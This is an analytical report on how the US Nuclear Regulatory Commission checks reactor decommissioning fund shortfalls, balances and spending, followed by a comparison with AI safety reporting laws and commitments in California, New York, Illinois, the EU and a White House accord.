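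| Reports due | Operating reactors | Total in funds at the previous year-end | Reactors short | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | – | – | 9 | 3 gaps closed within three months, the rest within a year |
| 2009 | 104 | $31.3 billion | 27 | Market gains, guarantees, new calculations and some higher customer charges |
| 2011 | 104 | $40.4 billion | At least 2: Limerick 1 and Byron 2 | Limerick 1: higher customer charges and a guarantee |
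| 2013 | 104 | $45.7 billion | 4 | Larger guarantees at 2, higher fund balances at 2 |
| 2015 | – | – | None outstanding | – |
| 2017 | – | – | None outstanding | – |
| 2019 | 98 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 95 | $71.1 billion | None after Exelon cancelled Byron's closure | Longer expected operation |
| 2023 | 93 | $67 billion | None | – |
| 2025 | 94 | $84 billion | None | – |

The four reactors that were short at the end of 2012 were Beaver Valley 1, Perry, Palisades in Michigan and Point Beach Unit 2. The owners of Beaver Valley 1 and Perry raised their parent guarantees within 90 days of the reports. At Palisades and Point Beach 2, the funds had grown enough to meet the requirement by the time the owners reported, less than three months into the new year.

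Point Beach had been short before. In a 2009 news story carried by CorpWatch's *US*, an FPL spokesman blamed "market conditions" for the underfunding at Point Beach and at Duane Arnold in Iowa. FPL's three underfunded reactors were evidently Point Beach's two and Duane Arnold's one. Point Beach 2 therefore fell short in two of three consecutive cycles, and a rising market closed at least the second gap. A fund that recovers this way has no extra protection when the market falls again.

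Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that every operating licensee met the funding requirements in the 2015 review. *Nuclear Power Operators Uniformly Show Decommissioning Funding Assurance, NRC Says* (ExchangeMonitor, 2018) reported that all licensees also showed funding assurance in the next review. These results do not rule out shortfalls that owners corrected before the NRC reached its conclusions. In October 2013, for example, the NRC concluded that no gap remained, although four reactors had been short at the end of 2012.

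The 2021 cycle included a different kind of shortfall, caused by a plan to close reactors early. In September 2020, Exelon told the NRC that it would close both Byron reactors within about a year. Lubinski (2021) wrote in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2021 Decommissioning Funding* that the company's own report had not shown reasonable assurance of enough money for either reactor with closure so near. After the Illinois legislature passed an energy bill that supported the reactors' continued operation, Exelon withdrew its closure notices on 15 September 2021, and the expected shutdown dates returned to 2044 and 2046.

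Restoring those dates gave Byron's funds at least 23 more years to grow. At 2 percent a year, that increases a balance by more than half. The NRC could then count both reactors as adequately funded. John Lubinski, who directed the office responsible for the review, also reported that the staff had identified no shortfalls as of 31 December 2020. On that date Exelon still intended to close the plant, so the staff's finding took into account a law passed nine months later.

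After the market fall of 2022, Lubinski (2023), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2023 Decommissioning Funding*, reported no shortfall at any of the 93 reactors, in contrast to the shortfalls reported in 2009. Total funds fell from $71.1 billion to about $67 billion, partly because three reactors had left the operating fleet and only one had joined it. The funds were in a stronger position before this downturn because they had grown by more than half between 2012 and 2020 while the number of operating reactors fell. The drop in total funds was also much smaller than the 13 percent average loss of 2006 to 2008, so 2022 was a milder test.

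The 2025 review again found no shortfall. Starting with the 2027 cycle, the NRC will replace its formal paper to the commissioners with a shorter note. Kock wrote that the note would identify licensees with deficiencies and summarise their plans for correcting them, and that a table of fund balances would remain public.

### What the NRC can order

Kock and Lubinski both cited the NRC's power under section 50.75 to change a licensee's schedule of deposits, but neither reported that the NRC used it in the 2021, 2023 or 2025 cycles. Leeds's papers on the 2009 and 2013 cycles don't mention the NRC ordering such a change either. In all five papers, the documented corrections came from the licensees, their rate regulators or the market.

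The NRC's reluctance in 2009 was partly legal. The Atomic Energy Act leaves the regulation of electricity rates to other authorities, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1983 that ratemaking remained with the states. Earlier guidance suggested that a utility should deposit each year roughly the remaining shortfall divided by the years left on its licence, but Leeds wrote that the staff had "never sought to require" strict adherence to such a schedule. The staff relied on state commissions and FERC, and knew of only one case in which a regulator had provisionally refused to let a utility recover decommissioning costs. The parties later settled that case, which involved $12 million.

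This explains the deference towards utilities better than it explains the long deadline for merchant plants. A merchant owner has no rate case to wait for and needs no state commission's permission to provide a guarantee. The NRC's power to change a deposit schedule is also less useful against an owner that has no schedule because it was supposed to have prepaid. The agency would have to rely on its broader authority to take other action, or on the funding requirement itself.

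The deadlines have limited legal force. According to Lubinski, the rule that licensees must correct a reported shortfall by the next report comes from the 2011 guide. The guide describes a way to resolve a shortfall that the NRC considers acceptable, but the commissioners did not write its deadlines into the regulation. Corrective plans can also lack legal force. Borchardt (2011), in *Options to Evaluate Requests to Use Discounted Parent Company Guarantees*, warned that a licensee's commitment to adjust its guarantee every year would not be enforceable unless the NRC put it into an order or a licence amendment.

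The NRC has more leverage when an owner needs its approval. When Entergy bought the FitzPatrick and Indian Point 3 reactors from New York's state power authority, the commissioners approved an unusual funding arrangement only because the NRC staff had attached conditions to it. An owner whose fund has fallen in value may have no application pending. For the 2009 shortfalls, the NRC still had a power it could threaten to use, which may have encouraged all the owners to send plans within six months of reporting.

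### Patience or luck

The case for patience is that most of the money was not due for decades. The funds recovered within two years, and owners avoided depositing cash they might not have needed. Kass could also point to plants that closed with underfunded trusts and still found the money, such as Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts and Connecticut Yankee. But both could charge their utility customers after closure, so they are weak evidence that a merchant owner could do the same. She also noted that bankruptcy courts had kept decommissioning trusts out of creditors' reach, which protects the money already in a fund but does not make up a shortfall.

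The quick recovery was lucky. An adviser to decommissioning funds told the 2011 workshop about a simulation of a fund with a shortfall under many possible paths for investment returns. Without new deposits, the fund's chance of reaching its goal ranged from about two in three to one in 100, depending on how fast decommissioning costs rose. The fund was hypothetical, so these were not the odds for the 27 reactors, but an owner who waited in good faith could have ended up further behind.

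Waiting for the market to recover had a second weakness, because a company can decide to close a reactor before the recovery comes. If one of the 16 merchant plants that were short in 2009 had closed then, its fund would have lost the years its owner was counting on for recovery. Byron came close to this in 2021, in a strong market, but a state law kept it open.

The evidence supports letting owners delay cash deposits better than it supports letting them delay a guarantee. A guarantee would have left the owner's money free while the market recovered, and would have protected the public if it did not. By the NRC's estimate, it would also have cost little. The 2013 cases of Beaver Valley 1 and Perry showed that an owner could provide one within 90 days. However, a parent company's guarantee earns no return and may fail when the parent does. Borchardt also worried that guarantees gave owners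 a reason to delay or stop deposits. Some parents might not have passed the financial test during a financial crisis, and their subsidiaries would then have needed more expensive cover from a bank.

Exelon accepted much less delay when its own money was at risk. In 2010 it transferred the closed Zion plant in Illinois to a contractor, ZionSolutions, for dismantling. The contracts gave ZionSolutions 30 days to report any shortfall to Exelon and 90 days to correct it. ZionSolutions had to maintain assurance worth 120 percent of the estimated cost, rising to 200 percent as the work advanced, and its parent had to give an unlimited guarantee. Zion was already closed, so its fund had less time to recover from a loss than an operating reactor's fund. But a merchant plant can close at short notice, and its fund would then also have less time to recover, while its owner could still have up to two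 years to correct a shortfall.

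## How the NRC checks the reports and the spending

NRC staff calculate each reactor's required amount themselves and compare it with the money the licensee reports. They have mostly accepted the licensee's own figures for the fund's balance and future deposits, and auditors have criticised them for it. Once a reactor closes, the staff also need to know whether the licensee is spending the money on decommissioning, but they can learn little about this from the annual reports.

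### The review of an operating reactor's report

The NRC's Financial Assessment Branch reviews the reports. In 2012 GAO described a procedure with up to five steps:

1. A reviewer calculates the formula amount for the reactor. If the licensee has a higher site-specific estimate, that becomes the required amount instead.
2. The reviewer adds any guarantees or other assurance to the fund's balance. If the total is at least the required amount, the reviewer finds reasonable assurance and stops there.
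3. If the total is lower, the reviewer projects the balance through the decommissioning period, allowing for growth.
4. If the projection and the other assurance still fall short, a second reviewer checks the result.
5. If the second reviewer agrees, the NRC may ask the licensee for more information and repeat the process.

Comanche Peak's two reactors would pass at the second step because their funds are well above the minimum. Braidwood 1 would need the projection because its fund is still below its minimum.

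In this version of the procedure, the second reviewer looked only at apparent shortfalls, so nobody would routinely have caught a report that the first reviewer passed by mistake. The branch seems to have closed that gap. Its staff now record both an initial and a secondary review, according to *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (Nuehring, 2025). Bert Nuehring is a partner at Crowe, an accounting and consulting firm that the NRC's inspector general hired to examine the agency's oversight of the funds.

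The staff's check on the preliminary cost estimate is not very demanding, even though NRC officials had relied on this later estimate for accuracy when they defended the formula. Under the guidance GAO described, the staff accept the estimate if it is at least as high as the formula amount. The formula amount is near the low end of decommissioning costs, so an estimate could pass this check and still be much too low. The site-specific estimate that follows within two years of shutdown gets more attention, because the licensee must explain why it differs from the formula amount.

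### GAO's own test of the funds

GAO began checking the funds before the first regular reports were available. In 1999, it found that 36 of 76 licensees had not accumulated enough money by the end of 1997, although 21 of them seemed to be catching up. In 2001, GAO found that the NRC's reviews of reactor sales were not always rigorous enough when the new owner planned to keep relying on periodic deposits.

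In October 2003, GAO published a test of the NRC's review of the 2001 reports, which had concluded that every owner appeared to be on track. The NRC's staff had first screened the reactors by comparing the share of the cost already in the fund with the share of the reactor's operating life that had passed. By this measure, the owners of 40 of the 104 licensed reactors were behind. The staff then looked at the owners' schedules of future deposits and passed all the reactors, because every schedule reached the target by the end of the licence.

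GAO compared each owner's fund with a benchmark:

**benchmark balance = share of operating life used × present value of the owner's share of the cost**

The present value is the sum that, if invested now, would grow to cover the cost by the end of the licence. Suppose an owner's share of the work would cost $400 million at today's prices, the reactor is 20 years into a 40-year licence, and the fund earns 2 percent a year above the growth of costs. The present value is $400 million / 1.02²⁰, or about $269 million, and the benchmark is half that, or $135 million. The NRC's screen would have required half the full $400 million, or $200 million.

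GAO's test of balances was therefore more lenient than the NRC's first screen, at least when both used the same cost estimate. But GAO did not let an owner pass merely because it planned to deposit more. It ran a second test instead, comparing the average deposit in 1999 and 2000 with the yearly amount the owner would need for the rest of the reactor's life. It applied both tests to each owner's trust fund for each reactor:

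| Test | Funds at or above benchmark | Funds below | Owners with a fund below | Reactors affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at the end of 2000 | 172 | 50 | 33 | 42, of which 13 closed |
| Recent deposits | 122 | 50 | 28 | 44, of which 10 closed |

The first test covered 222 funds belonging to 99 owners. GAO had no deposit figures for 50 of these funds, so the second test was less complete. Of the 33 owners with low balances, 26 supplied deposit figures, and only 8 of those 26 appeared to be making up the shortfall. Twenty owners, with interests in 31 reactors, were behind on both tests. Twelve of those 20 would have been behind on both even under GAO's optimistic assumptions about costs and returns.

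The industry's funds together held $26.9 billion, 47 percent more than GAO thought necessary at that point. But an owner with a surplus generally cannot transfer it to one with a shortfall, so the total is weak evidence of whether each reactor's owners could pay. The surplus also depended on GAO's assumptions, and shrank to 0.2 percent under the pessimistic ones.

### Why the two agencies disagreed

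GAO thought the NRC relied too much on what owners planned to do. Owners did not have to report their recent deposits, and the NRC did not check whether they were keeping to their deposit schedules. GAO found that one owner had deposited about $1.5 million, or 39 percent, less than it had told the NRC it would. The schedules also depended on the investment return each owner assumed. The three co-owners of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa assumed returns between 2 and 7 percent a year above the growth in costs. Over 20 years, a dollar would grow to $1.49 at 2 percent and $3.87 at 7 percent.

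The other problem concerned the 43 reactors with more than one owner. The NRC added the co-owners' funds together and checked whether the total was reasonable. For example, if two equal owners should have saved $200 million between them by a given date, and one had $130 million and the other $70 million, the reactor would pass even though the second owner was $30 million short. NRC officials told GAO that the regulations did not prevent the agency from making one owner pay for another. But its policy was to respect the agreed shares except in highly unusual circumstances, when public health and safety required otherwise. The combined total therefore included surpluses that the NRC did not normally expect to be able to use to cover another owner's shortfall.

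The NRC (2004) rejected GAO's recommendations in a letter to Congress from its chairman, Nils Diaz. It argued that GAO had given recent deposits too much weight, because owners adjust them whenever cost estimates, investment returns or electricity rates change. It said that about 90 percent of owners could collect the money over the life of the reactor, and that a rate regulator could raise their charges if earlier assumptions proved wrong. It added that a common benchmark might interfere with the states' control of rates. The NRC was not a party to the co-owners' private contracts and saw no need to measure each owner against them.

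The point about deposits has some merit, since two years are a small sample. But if deposits vary that much, a schedule for the next 20 or 30 years is not strong evidence either. It would have been better to compare each owner's deposits with its previous schedule and ask about any difference, without requiring every owner to save at the same rate. This would have left ratemaking to the states. The NRC's argument about co-owners is less convincing, because its policy of respecting their agreed shares made those private contracts relevant to who would pay.

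GAO had also recommended that the NRC establish criteria for acting when an owner was not saving enough. The NRC already had such criteria for reactor safety, in a table that matched the seriousness of an inspection finding to a range of responses. It replied that financial cases varied too much, and that a fixed response might be wrong for a particular owner. One owner might have six years left on its licence and another 30. An owner might also have a rate case pending, a guarantee available, or plans for a long period of storage.

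By 2012, the NRC had moved closer to GAO's position. It had written guidance on when reviewers should ask a licensee about a shortfall, revised it several times, and recorded how staff should handle the 2009 shortfalls. It had also used its enforcement process in three cases of deficient reporting since 2009. Officials told GAO that the process had been effective, partly because it makes information about an apparent violation public. GAO did not name the licensees.

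### Checking the money in the bank

The calculations are of little use if the reported balance is wrong. In 2006, the NRC's inspector general found that the agency relied on licensees' figures without verifying them. In response, NRC staff began visiting licensees' offices and comparing the balances in the funding reports with year-end bank statements.

Between April 2008 and October 2010, NRC staff made 136 of these checks at 35 locations. NRC officials told GAO that the figures had matched with one exception, and that no licensee had overstated its balance. GAO then examined the one-page forms on which staff had ticked "yes" or "no" to show whether the two figures agreed. On 49 forms, or 36 percent, the reviewer had ticked both boxes or neither. Some reviewers wrote down both balances, while others wrote only a comment such as "no problem". As of October 2011, the NRC had no written procedure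 for the checks.

The NRC's records therefore could not fully support its claim to have found almost nothing wrong, though this is not evidence that any licensee misreported its balance. Officials were already citing the lack of findings, along with a tight budget, as reasons to consider ending the checks. GAO recommended that the NRC write a procedure and keep checking, and the NRC agreed.

The checks did continue for a while. The NRC's *Reactor Decommissioning Financial Assurance Working Group Final Report* (2020) recounts that staff had sampled more than 100 account statements by June 2014 without finding a significant discrepancy. The commissioners then accepted a staff recommendation to make the checks only as needed, in a decision dated February 2015. Four circumstances could justify one:

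- the authorities indict or convict the licensee or its representatives for financial fraud;
- the licensee or its parent declares bankruptcy;
- a licensing action, such as a licence transfer, reveals a significant fall in the fund that may affect decommissioning;
- the staff substantiate an allegation that a licensee misstated its balance or made improper withdrawals.

By the time any of the four conditions is met, the NRC would probably know that something was wrong. A licensee that overstated its balance by a modest amount might never meet one. The risk is small, since an independent trustee holds the money and years of checks had found no such case. But the checks also gave licensees a reason to be careful, and the NRC could have dropped the office visits without giving up nearly all checks. An official had told GAO that reviewers could verify balances as part of the ordinary report review.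 In 2025, Financial Assessment Branch staff told Nuehring that they rarely used the checks.

The larger omission GAO found was that the NRC had never reviewed whether merchant plants' trusts complied with its limits on investing in reactor owners. The NRC also did not require licensees to report how they had invested the money. Officials said they had few staff and lacked the financial expertise to evaluate compliance.

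FERC sets the investment standards for public utilities, which owned about half of the 104 reactors then operating. These utilities send FERC a yearly statement of their balances and investments. But FERC officials told GAO that they reviewed compliance only when someone alerted them to a problem. Two people who worked with the funds told GAO that a small but growing number of licensees were considering hedge funds, which carry risks that ordinary shares and bonds do not. The NRC agreed to consider reviewing a sample of licensees' investments. Without such reviews, compliance with the investment limits depends on the trustees and investment managers who apply them.

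### How the test changes after shutdown

After shutdown, NRC staff compare the remaining money each year with the remaining cost of decommissioning. The licensee no longer has years to correct a shortfall, because the report that shows one must also include extra financial assurance to cover it.

At the end of 2024, six of the 23 closed reactors had less in their funds than the work would cost, according to the table that the NRC published with its 2025 review:

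| Reactor | Fund ($ million) | Remaining cost ($ million) | Gap ($ million) | Years until licence ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 1 | 633.1 | 892.2 | 259.1 | 57 |
| Peach Bottom 1 | 178.7 | 258.8 | 80.0 | 10 |
| Duane Arnold | 694.0 | 744.0 | 50.0 | 56 |
| Three Mile Island 2 | 794.6 | 842.9 | 48.3 | 32 |
| San Onofre 2 | 1,221.2 | 1,248.0 | 26.8 | 29 |
| Fermi 1 | 3.1 | 27.5 | 24.4 | 8 |

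For most of these reactors, the staff could count on future earnings. Duane Arnold's fund would close its gap in less than four years if it grew at 2 percent and nothing were spent, and its schedule ran for 56 years. Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania could not pass this way. Even if its licensee spent nothing for ten years, the fund would reach only about $218 million, $41 million too little. The licensee relies instead on charges to electricity customers, which it can ask the state to adjust. Fermi 1 in Michigan has very little cash, but its owner, DTE Energy, has guaranteed $35 million, which is more than the gap.

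Unlike the formula, this comparison relies on the licensee's own estimate of the remaining cost, so an optimistic estimate can make the fund look sufficient when it isn't. The best regular evidence of whether those estimates are accurate is how each year's actual costs compare with what the licensee had expected for that work.

An optimistic cost estimate can also make it easier to justify taking money out of a decommissioning fund. The funds for fifteen closed reactors exceeded their estimated remaining costs by a combined $2.6 billion or so. Their licensees may have to store spent fuel for decades, which the fund does not normally cover. A licensee can ask for an exemption to spend some of the money on spent fuel or on restoring the site. Branch staff told Nuehring that they had never received a request for any other purpose. They keep a list of the exemptions, but no written policy clearly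 defines how they should review a request. An exemption makes sensible use of idle money when the surplus is real, but it helps to create a shortfall if the licensee has underestimated the remaining work.

### Checking what licensees spend

A licensee in decommissioning can normally withdraw money without telling the NRC first. The money must pay for legitimate decommissioning work, and the withdrawal must leave enough to keep the reactor in safe storage and must not prevent the licensee from making up any shortfall. The licensee applies these conditions itself, so the NRC has to find mistakes afterwards.

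Nuehring tested how well the annual reports help with this. Licensees submitted 70 of them between 2020 and 2024. Eight lacked the estimates needed for a comparison, which left 62:

| Actual costs compared with the estimate | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below the estimate | 13 | 21% |
| Above it, with a reasonable explanation | 38 | 61% |
| Above it, with no explanation | 11 | 18% |

Costs were therefore above the estimate in 79 percent of the reports. Some of those projects may still have been within their total budget, because a licensee that does next year's work early will overspend this year and underspend later. Licensees gave timing as one of their explanations. But timing alone should have made underspending about as common as overspending, so the pattern suggests that many of the estimates were too low. The figures count reports and do not show how much money was involved.

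The branch normally investigates when costs are at least 25 percent above the estimate, and seven of the 11 unexplained cases met that threshold. Staff first look for a revised decommissioning plan from the licensee. If that does not explain the difference, they tell the site's inspector, who sends the licensee a request for information. The branch told Nuehring that it is usually satisfied with the reply. Nuehring considered this process sufficient but did not report its results for the seven cases.

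The reports are less useful for finding improper spending, because they give totals. In 2023 and 2024, the NRC identified four violations in which a licensee had used decommissioning money for something else, and inspectors found all four during routine inspections. The table compares the amounts with the funds' balances at the end of 2024:

| Site | Amount misused | Balance of the fund or funds | Share of the balance |
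|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim | $84,000 | $484.7 million | 0.017% |
| Indian Point, three reactors | $63,000 | $1,661.3 million | 0.004% |
| Oyster Creek | $62,000 | $362.4 million | 0.017% |
| Palisades | $57,000 | $568.9 million | 0.010% |
| Total | $266,000 | $3,077.3 million | 0.009% |

These sums were far too small to threaten the decommissioning of any site. It is more worrying that the same company, Holtec Decommissioning International, was responsible for the work at all four. This could reflect a weakness in how Holtec allocated costs, or inspectors may have looked harder at its other sites after finding the first case. It is also impossible to tell from these four cases how much improper spending the inspectors missed.

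Decommissioning inspectors could well have missed some problems, because they have no financial background or training. They mainly check that the work is safe. Some called the Financial Assessment Branch before an inspection or invited its staff to take part, but nobody required them to. An NRC working group recommended a training programme in April 2020, noting that owners were increasingly transferring closed reactors to specialist companies, which dismantle them faster and so withdraw the decommissioning money faster. Five years later, Nuehring was still recommending training.

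The branch had also missed a condition in one of its licences. Two licensees must notify the NRC before they withdraw money, but the agency kept no list of such conditions, and the staff Nuehring interviewed knew of only one of them. A notice Nuehring examined gave the purpose of the withdrawal only as radiological decommissioning, which would not have helped a reviewer judge whether the expense was legitimate.

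Operating plants receive even less scrutiny of this kind. According to Nuehring, a licensee may use up to 3 percent of the fund, which can be more than $10 million at a large reactor, before it submits a decommissioning plan. The biennial reports he examined gave the amount withdrawn but not what it had paid for, and he found no record that the NRC had checked how the money was spent. He recommended monitoring these withdrawals and reviewing the spending in more detail before and after shutdown.

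### The new inspection procedure and the overall verdict

Inspectors used to ask about the funds during their general annual inspection. The NRC's *Financial Assurance at Decommissioning Power Reactors* (2025) moved these questions into a separate inspection starting on 1 July, six weeks before Nuehring submitted the assessment. At least one member of the Financial Assessment Branch should take part, and the branch should lead in deciding what to examine. The inspector can request documents, compare a sample of expenses with the work done at the site, and interview the licensee.

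This brings financial expertise into the inspection, but staff inspect only when they see a reason, and the NRC tells them the bar for starting an inspection should be very low. Inspectors should expect to spend four to eight hours on each one and consider working remotely. The procedure lists no new training for them.

It also suggests how to decide whether to treat a questionable expense as more than a minor violation. One factor is whether the issue affects more than 0.1 percent of the fund. At Pilgrim, that would be about $485,000, nearly six times what Holtec misused there, and the other three cases would also fall well below the threshold. Staff should also consider the purpose of the spending and whether it points to a wider failure, so four similar cases at one company might still qualify. But if staff gave most weight to the percentage, they could dismiss the only kind of misuse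 they have recently found.

Nuehring concluded overall that the NRC had "demonstrated adequate oversight" of compliance with its rules on the funds. He sampled ten inspection reports and ten biennial reports and read every annual report from closed reactors for 2020 to 2024. All of them contained the required information. His assessment was a consulting engagement, not an audit, and he interviewed no inspectors.

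The verdict is fair as a judgement of whether the staff followed the existing rules, but it is weaker evidence that licensees spent the money properly. The regulation requires a closed reactor's new cost estimate to reflect any difference between actual and expected costs, and a licensee can comply without explaining that difference. This is how 11 reports could leave cost overruns unexplained and still pass Nuehring's test.

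Nuehring also advised the NRC to write down who does what in the reviews. Staff replied that they understood their responsibilities and that the effort would outweigh the benefit. They may be right about experienced reviewers, but GAO had traced the unclear bank-statement forms to the same lack of written procedures.

### Reactors that return to service

Some closed reactors are preparing to operate again, and their funds still contain money meant for dismantling them. In September 2023, the owner of Palisades asked the NRC for permission to resume operation. The plant remained officially in decommissioning while its owner prepared to run it, until it formally returned to operating status on 25 August 2025.

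The licensee kept withdrawing money from the fund after deciding to pursue the restart. It told the NRC that it was reimbursing itself for earlier decommissioning work, and supplied the dates and amounts. Nuehring found no rule or guidance that called for those details. The NRC's project manager had set up a separate file to keep staff time on the restart apart from time on decommissioning, but the file could not show how the licensee was using the money it withdrew.

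Two more plants may soon be in the same position. Constellation wants to restart Three Mile Island 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center, and NextEra wants to restart Duane Arnold. Nuehring advised the NRC to turn its Palisades practices into a formal policy, including a licence condition on the use of the fund, and to consider requiring plants that restart to notify it of every withdrawal. A notice would be most useful before a plant changes status, when decommissioning and restart work can happen at the same site. It would need to describe the expense more precisely than the notice Nuehring examined.

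### What the NRC will publish from 2027

The staff have reported their findings to the commissioners in a public paper every two years, with one table for operating reactors and another for closed ones. For the 2025 cycle, Kock reported that the operating reactors and all 23 closed ones met the reporting and funding requirements.

The shorter note that replaces this paper starting with the 2027 cycle should save time in years when nearly every licensee passes. Kock promised that a table of the funds would stay public but did not promise the same for the note. She said the table would be similar to the one for operating reactors and would cover each power reactor licensee. If it does not also include the remaining costs of closed reactors, outsiders will have to collect those figures from the individual annual reports. If the NRC does not publish the note, readers may not be able to tell from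 the table alone why the staff accepted a fund that was below its required amount.

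## What AI developers must now report or commit to safety

A nuclear funding report compares a fund with a required amount. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to report on safety, but their reports describe risks, precautions and incidents. None of the rules and commitments in this table requires a developer to hold a set amount of money, staff or computing power for safety, or to report how much it holds.

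| Rule or commitment | Status in December 2026 | What is reported | Who receives it | Resources mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, new models, risks from internal use, incidents | The public; a state emergency office for internal risks and incidents | No amount |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Auditors' methods and independence | A state agency and the legislature | The auditor's sources of funding |
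| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, plus ownership | The public; a state financial regulator | A share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, plus yearly audits from 2028 | The public; state authorities for incidents | A share of the act's administrative costs |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | "Appropriate" resources, no amount |
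| White House accord | Voluntary | Results of internal and external checks | A committee of the company's own board | No amount |

### California's reports and auditors

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Most of its duties fall on large developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. California uses these computing and revenue thresholds only to decide which companies the act covers.

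A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes the company's approach to ten matters, such as deciding when a model is dangerous, protecting unreleased models from theft and using outside evaluators. It also covers how the company checks whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing a model. The act does not define "adequate", so each developer sets its own standard, whereas a reactor owner cannot certify a funding amount below the NRC's minimum.

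A developer could pledge a specific amount in its framework, such as a minimum share of its computing power for safety research. The pledge would have some legal force, because the state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and a smaller share for a bigger one. The developer could also lower the amount if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

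Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement with each new model. Their other reports are confidential. They normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. None of these reports has to include the number of people working on safety or their budget.

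Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813 lets AI auditors apply for state designation as independent verification organisations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one. These organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding change that could affect their independence.

Starting in 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with California's AI laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that each audit report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and how it should correct any deficiencies. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had met its standards without considering whether it had enough safety staff.

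Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend stronger measures by 16 November. The agency had to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and auditors inside frontier companies who would verify risk assessments. Mondaq's list of these measures does not include a minimum for safety spending.

### New York's disclosures and Illinois's audits

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and nearly the same list of subjects for the safety framework, but it is stricter about timing. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree before they can submit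 summaries of internal risk on any schedule other than every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and need only notify the state.

The New York duty closest in form to a nuclear funding report is a disclosure statement that large developers must renew every two years, and whenever the model changes ownership or the information in the statement changes materially. A large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The bill lists its contents as names, addresses, contacts and major owners, including anyone with a stake of at least 5 percent in a privately held company. The state could use this information to find the people responsible for a developer that collapsed, but not to learn whether they had money to deal with what was left. The office can require further information, so it might be able to ask about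 safety resources without a new law, though the bill does not direct it to.

Large developers must also pay a share of the regulator's cost of administering the RAISE Act. This is the only payment the Act requires apart from penalties. A developer could pay its full share and still spend very little on making its own models safe.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this, and that the Illinois act has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according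 to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

The auditors will check whether companies comply with the act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it. But a company that promises few tests and runs them all may do better in the audit than one that promises many and misses some. The NRC's closed-reactor reports had a similar weakness, since licensees could comply without explaining cost overruns.

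Illinois developers will also file disclosure statements and pay proportional fees to cover the cost of administering the act, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. As in New York, the fees do not pay for a developer's own safety work.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union comes closer to asking developers about their resources. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

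The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. They also commit to having management oversee the resources, including staff, money and computing power, given to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These are the right resources to count, but the code requires only that they be "appropriate" to the risk, so two companies with similar models could allocate very different amounts and both claim to comply.

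The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is less specific. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments, under which each company will have "robust" internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports.

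The accord lets each company decide the size of its internal team, so five people could satisfy it as well as 500. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. For now, even two diligent companies could therefore produce results that nobody can compare. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law. If the companies agree on a common way to count safety staff or spending, a later law could use it.

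### A continuing share of spending

Some researchers and companies have voluntarily specified an amount of resources for AI safety. In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They repeated the figure in *Science* in 2024.

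A requirement to spend a share of the budget on safety is easy to state, and the amount rises with the budget, so a company expanding its research would have to expand its safety work too. It also doesn't require estimating what it would cost to make AI safe, which nobody can do with much confidence. But a third of the budget could be too little for a dangerous model or more than a cautious company could usefully spend.

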